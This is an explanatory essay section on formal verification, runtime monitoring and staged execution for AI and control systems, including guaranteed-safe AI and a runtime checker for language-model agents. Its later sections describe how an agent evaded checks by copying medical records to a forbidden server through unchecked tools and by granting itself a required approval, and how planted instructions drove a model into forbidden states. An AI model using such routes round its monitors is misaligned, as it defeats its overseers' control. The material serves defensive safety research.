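According to Manganaris and colleagues, tools that propagate sets of states have worked mainly on simple simulated systems, such as a mass pushed along a line, a quadrotor drone or a simplified car. The neural networks involved are usually shallow or moderately deep, pass information only from input to output, and have piecewise-linear activations. The tools also need a highly accurate model of the system, usually one without randomness. Li and colleagues show how to include disturbances of a limited size, but the proof then holds only up to that size.

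The work of verifying a system can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If a verifier had to cut each variable into ten parts, a pendulum with two variables would need 100 boxes. A drone moving in a vertical plane has six variables and would need a million, and one moving freely has twelve and would need a trillion. Good verifiers split only where their bounds are too loose, which greatly reduces the work but doesn't remove the problem. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a proof about a robot that steers by camera also needs a model of what the camera would show in every state.

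The robot controllers that lost most of their success when testers moved a camera are therefore far beyond what these tools can analyse. Manganaris and colleagues describe first attempts to analyse transformers, the type of network behind many of these controllers. They expect that researchers will have to accept weaker guarantees for large controllers, such as a bound on the probability of failure over a short period.

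### The argument for guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending proofs from small controllers to AI systems in general. In its design, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the outputs meet the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that they don't. The verifier can check a plan without examining the network that produced it, which avoids the difficulty of proving properties of large networks.

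The argument starts from the premise that testing alone can't justify high confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Other support comes from the calculations for aircraft software, which deal with rare failures, and from KataGo's defeats by adaptive opponents after each repair.

It is harder to accept that anyone can model the world well enough. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. JPL used a verification tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the software that landed Perseverance in 2021, but that proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing as a whole. One analysis cited in the essay attributes only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. Biology is much harder to model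 than a landing. The essay argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating a human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

A commenter on the essay calls its objection a straw man, since Dalrymple and colleagues propose much narrower proofs, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. But they also propose a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below some bound, and the essay's objection to that proposal is a serious one.

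Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can check them. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then accurate models of the world must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because an AI needs only one working plan and can correct its mistakes along the way, as a controller does, whereas a proof has to cover everything that might happen.

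The model can include its own uncertainty, but the guarantee then weakens as the plan gets longer. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

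The argument also requires a specification that captures what people care about. A plan to vent a reactor's contents into the air would satisfy a specification that mentions only temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that an easily measured substitute for "harm" can stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. A programmer commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* says that someone can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but that proving it never damages any other computer would require knowing every flaw in those computers. One such flaw might be an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database that a series of ordinary requests could trigger.

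Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers there that engineers should design systems to be verifiable and protect specific things, such as cryptographic keys, against a specified class of attackers. This makes the specification much easier to write, but another commenter notes that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure.

The last premise is that verification will become practical. Proofs about even simple software took scarce experts a lot of work in 2024, but Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of it. A short, trusted program can check a proof, so the AI that finds the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy. AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of research-level theorems, which makes this premise considerably stronger. This progress doesn't strengthen the other two premises, because faster proving doesn't show whether the model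 or the specification is right. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critique published by the research group FAR.AI, adds that using AI only to write verified software would not be competitive with building generally capable AI.

The proposal is more convincing for machines with a clear boundary and a short list of forbidden outcomes, such as a reactor or an electronic lock, than for a chatbot whose advice could affect people in too many ways to list.

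### Switching to a trusted controller in time

A small verified controller can protect a system whose main controller is too large to verify. In *runtime assurance*, a monitor watches the system and switches to a simpler, trusted controller before the *last recoverable state*, after which that controller could no longer keep the system safe. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that an off switch may not be enough, because disabling the controller of a moving car would itself be dangerous. In their driving example, the main system must satisfy a full set of rules in the conditions it was designed for, and a backup satisfies a smaller set of core rules in all other conditions.

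Engineers can find the last recoverable state by running reachability analysis backwards. They start from the unsafe set and compute every state from which the worst disturbances could force the system into it. One exact method treats the disturbances as an opponent in a game, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. Neural networks can approximate this set of states for larger systems, though an approximation needs its own proof before anyone can rely on it.

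In the reactor example, the trusted controller could shut off the feed. The valve may take two minutes to close, during which the temperature can rise 4.3 °C. At full throughput, the last recoverable temperature is therefore 85.7 °C, not 90 °C. The sensor may also read 2 °C too low, and if the monitor checks every 30 seconds, the temperature can rise another 1.1 °C between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch to the trusted controller when the sensor reads 82.6 °C. If the reactor normally runs at 80 °C, a small fluctuation could shut it down unnecessarily, and the operators may be tempted to raise the threshold.

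A monitor can detect a problem sooner by comparing live measurements with the plan's predicted course. Vyas and colleagues recommend this for slow actions. The digital twin computes the prediction once, before execution, and the monitor checks measurements against it throughout. Suppose the real cooling is 54 kW but the twin's figure is 60 kW. Under the 55% plan, the twin predicts that the temperature will fall by 0.25 °C a minute, but it rises by 0.05 °C a minute. The predicted and measured temperatures differ by 2 °C after about seven minutes, whereas an alarm set at 90 °C would take 160 minutes to go off from a starting temperature of 82 °C. A constant sensor error doesn't affect the comparison, because it shifts every reading equally.

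Other monitors look for unfamiliar states, or use a model that understands images to check whether the robot seems to be making progress. Manganaris and colleagues report that such monitors have worked on real robots with one and two arms, but the monitors give weaker guarantees than a proof. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable warning sign, as it was for the plans that succeeded only in a faulty world model.

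A monitor helps only if there is something safe to switch to. If the feed valve has jammed open, a controller that shuts off the feed is useless, whatever the temperature when it takes over. A household robot carrying a pan of hot oil can't safely go limp. A backup may be no better than the main controller if both rely on the same broken sensor.

### Checking each action of a language-model agent

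An agent's actions can each look harmless but together violate a rule. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that arranges medical evacuations. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, edits the cargo list's free text to mention ammunition, and then sends the aircraft across. To block that last step, a monitor has to track the aircraft's location, keep a record of the marking, and check the meaning of the text.

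The system intercepts every tool call and first runs it on a *shadow copy*, a simulated version of the current situation. It checks where people and data would end up, whether the required approvals came in time, and what the texts contain. If the result breaks a rule, the system blocks the call and gives the agent the reason. A call takes effect in the real situation only after it passes these checks.

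In 400 simulated missions, a scripted planner that didn't know the rules for sharing medical records broke those rules 77% of the time without the checks and never with the checks. The checks reduced the share of missions that delivered the record from 100% to 85%, and every abandoned mission had no permitted destination available. About 80% of the missions with at least one refusal still ended in a permitted delivery. The checks took about five microseconds per call. By comparison, a filter that judged each call separately missed six of nine designed attacks and refused a third of the legitimate sequences.

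These numbers probably overstate how well the system works, because the researchers wrote both the rules and the attacks. The text check looks for a fixed list of words, so an attacker could avoid it by rephrasing. The only test with a language model used a small one, Llama 3.2 3B, for twelve runs per condition. With planted instructions, the model reached the forbidden state in six runs without the checks and in none with them. The checks also interfered with harmless work, refusing an average of 4.6 calls per run when nobody had planted instructions.

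Attempts to get around the checks revealed two gaps. The rule on where medical records could be stored was correct, but three of the five tools that could place a record somewhere skipped the location check, so an agent could copy the record straight to a forbidden server. The agent could also give itself the approval that a rule required. Kekatos and colleagues closed both gaps by routing all five tools through the check and accepting approvals only from someone other than the agent.

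### Staged execution and actions that can't be undone

*Staged execution* limits the damage from failures that the earlier checks missed. The operator carries out the plan in small steps or on a small scale, and continues only if the results so far are good. After repairing the reactor's cooling, for example, the operator could raise throughput by five percentage points at a time and measure the spare cooling capacity after each step.

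A small first stage of a rollout reliably reveals only common failures. Suppose an agent proposes a software change for 1,000 servers, and the change would break 5% of them. Trying it on ten servers first gives only about a 40% chance of seeing a failure. The first stage can also end too soon to catch a fault, for example if it lasts an hour and the fault takes a week to appear. An attacker who has planted malicious code in the change can wait until it is on every server before activating it.

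Staging also works only if the operator can stop or go back. Kekatos and colleagues' system can always undo a trial call because the call has changed only a simulation. In the real world, how long the operator can go back depends on the order of the steps. A company that moves its records to a new database can copy them, compare the two versions, switch its staff over, and delete the old database a month later. Until then, it can return to the old database, although it has to carry over any records added since the switch. If it deleted the old database first, it would save some storage but lose the ability to return before knowing whether the new one worked.

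If the plan is to vent the reactor's contents, no stage of the venting can be undone. A monitor can stop it early, but even the first stage may do harm, so the decision to vent depends on evidence gathered before the valve opens.
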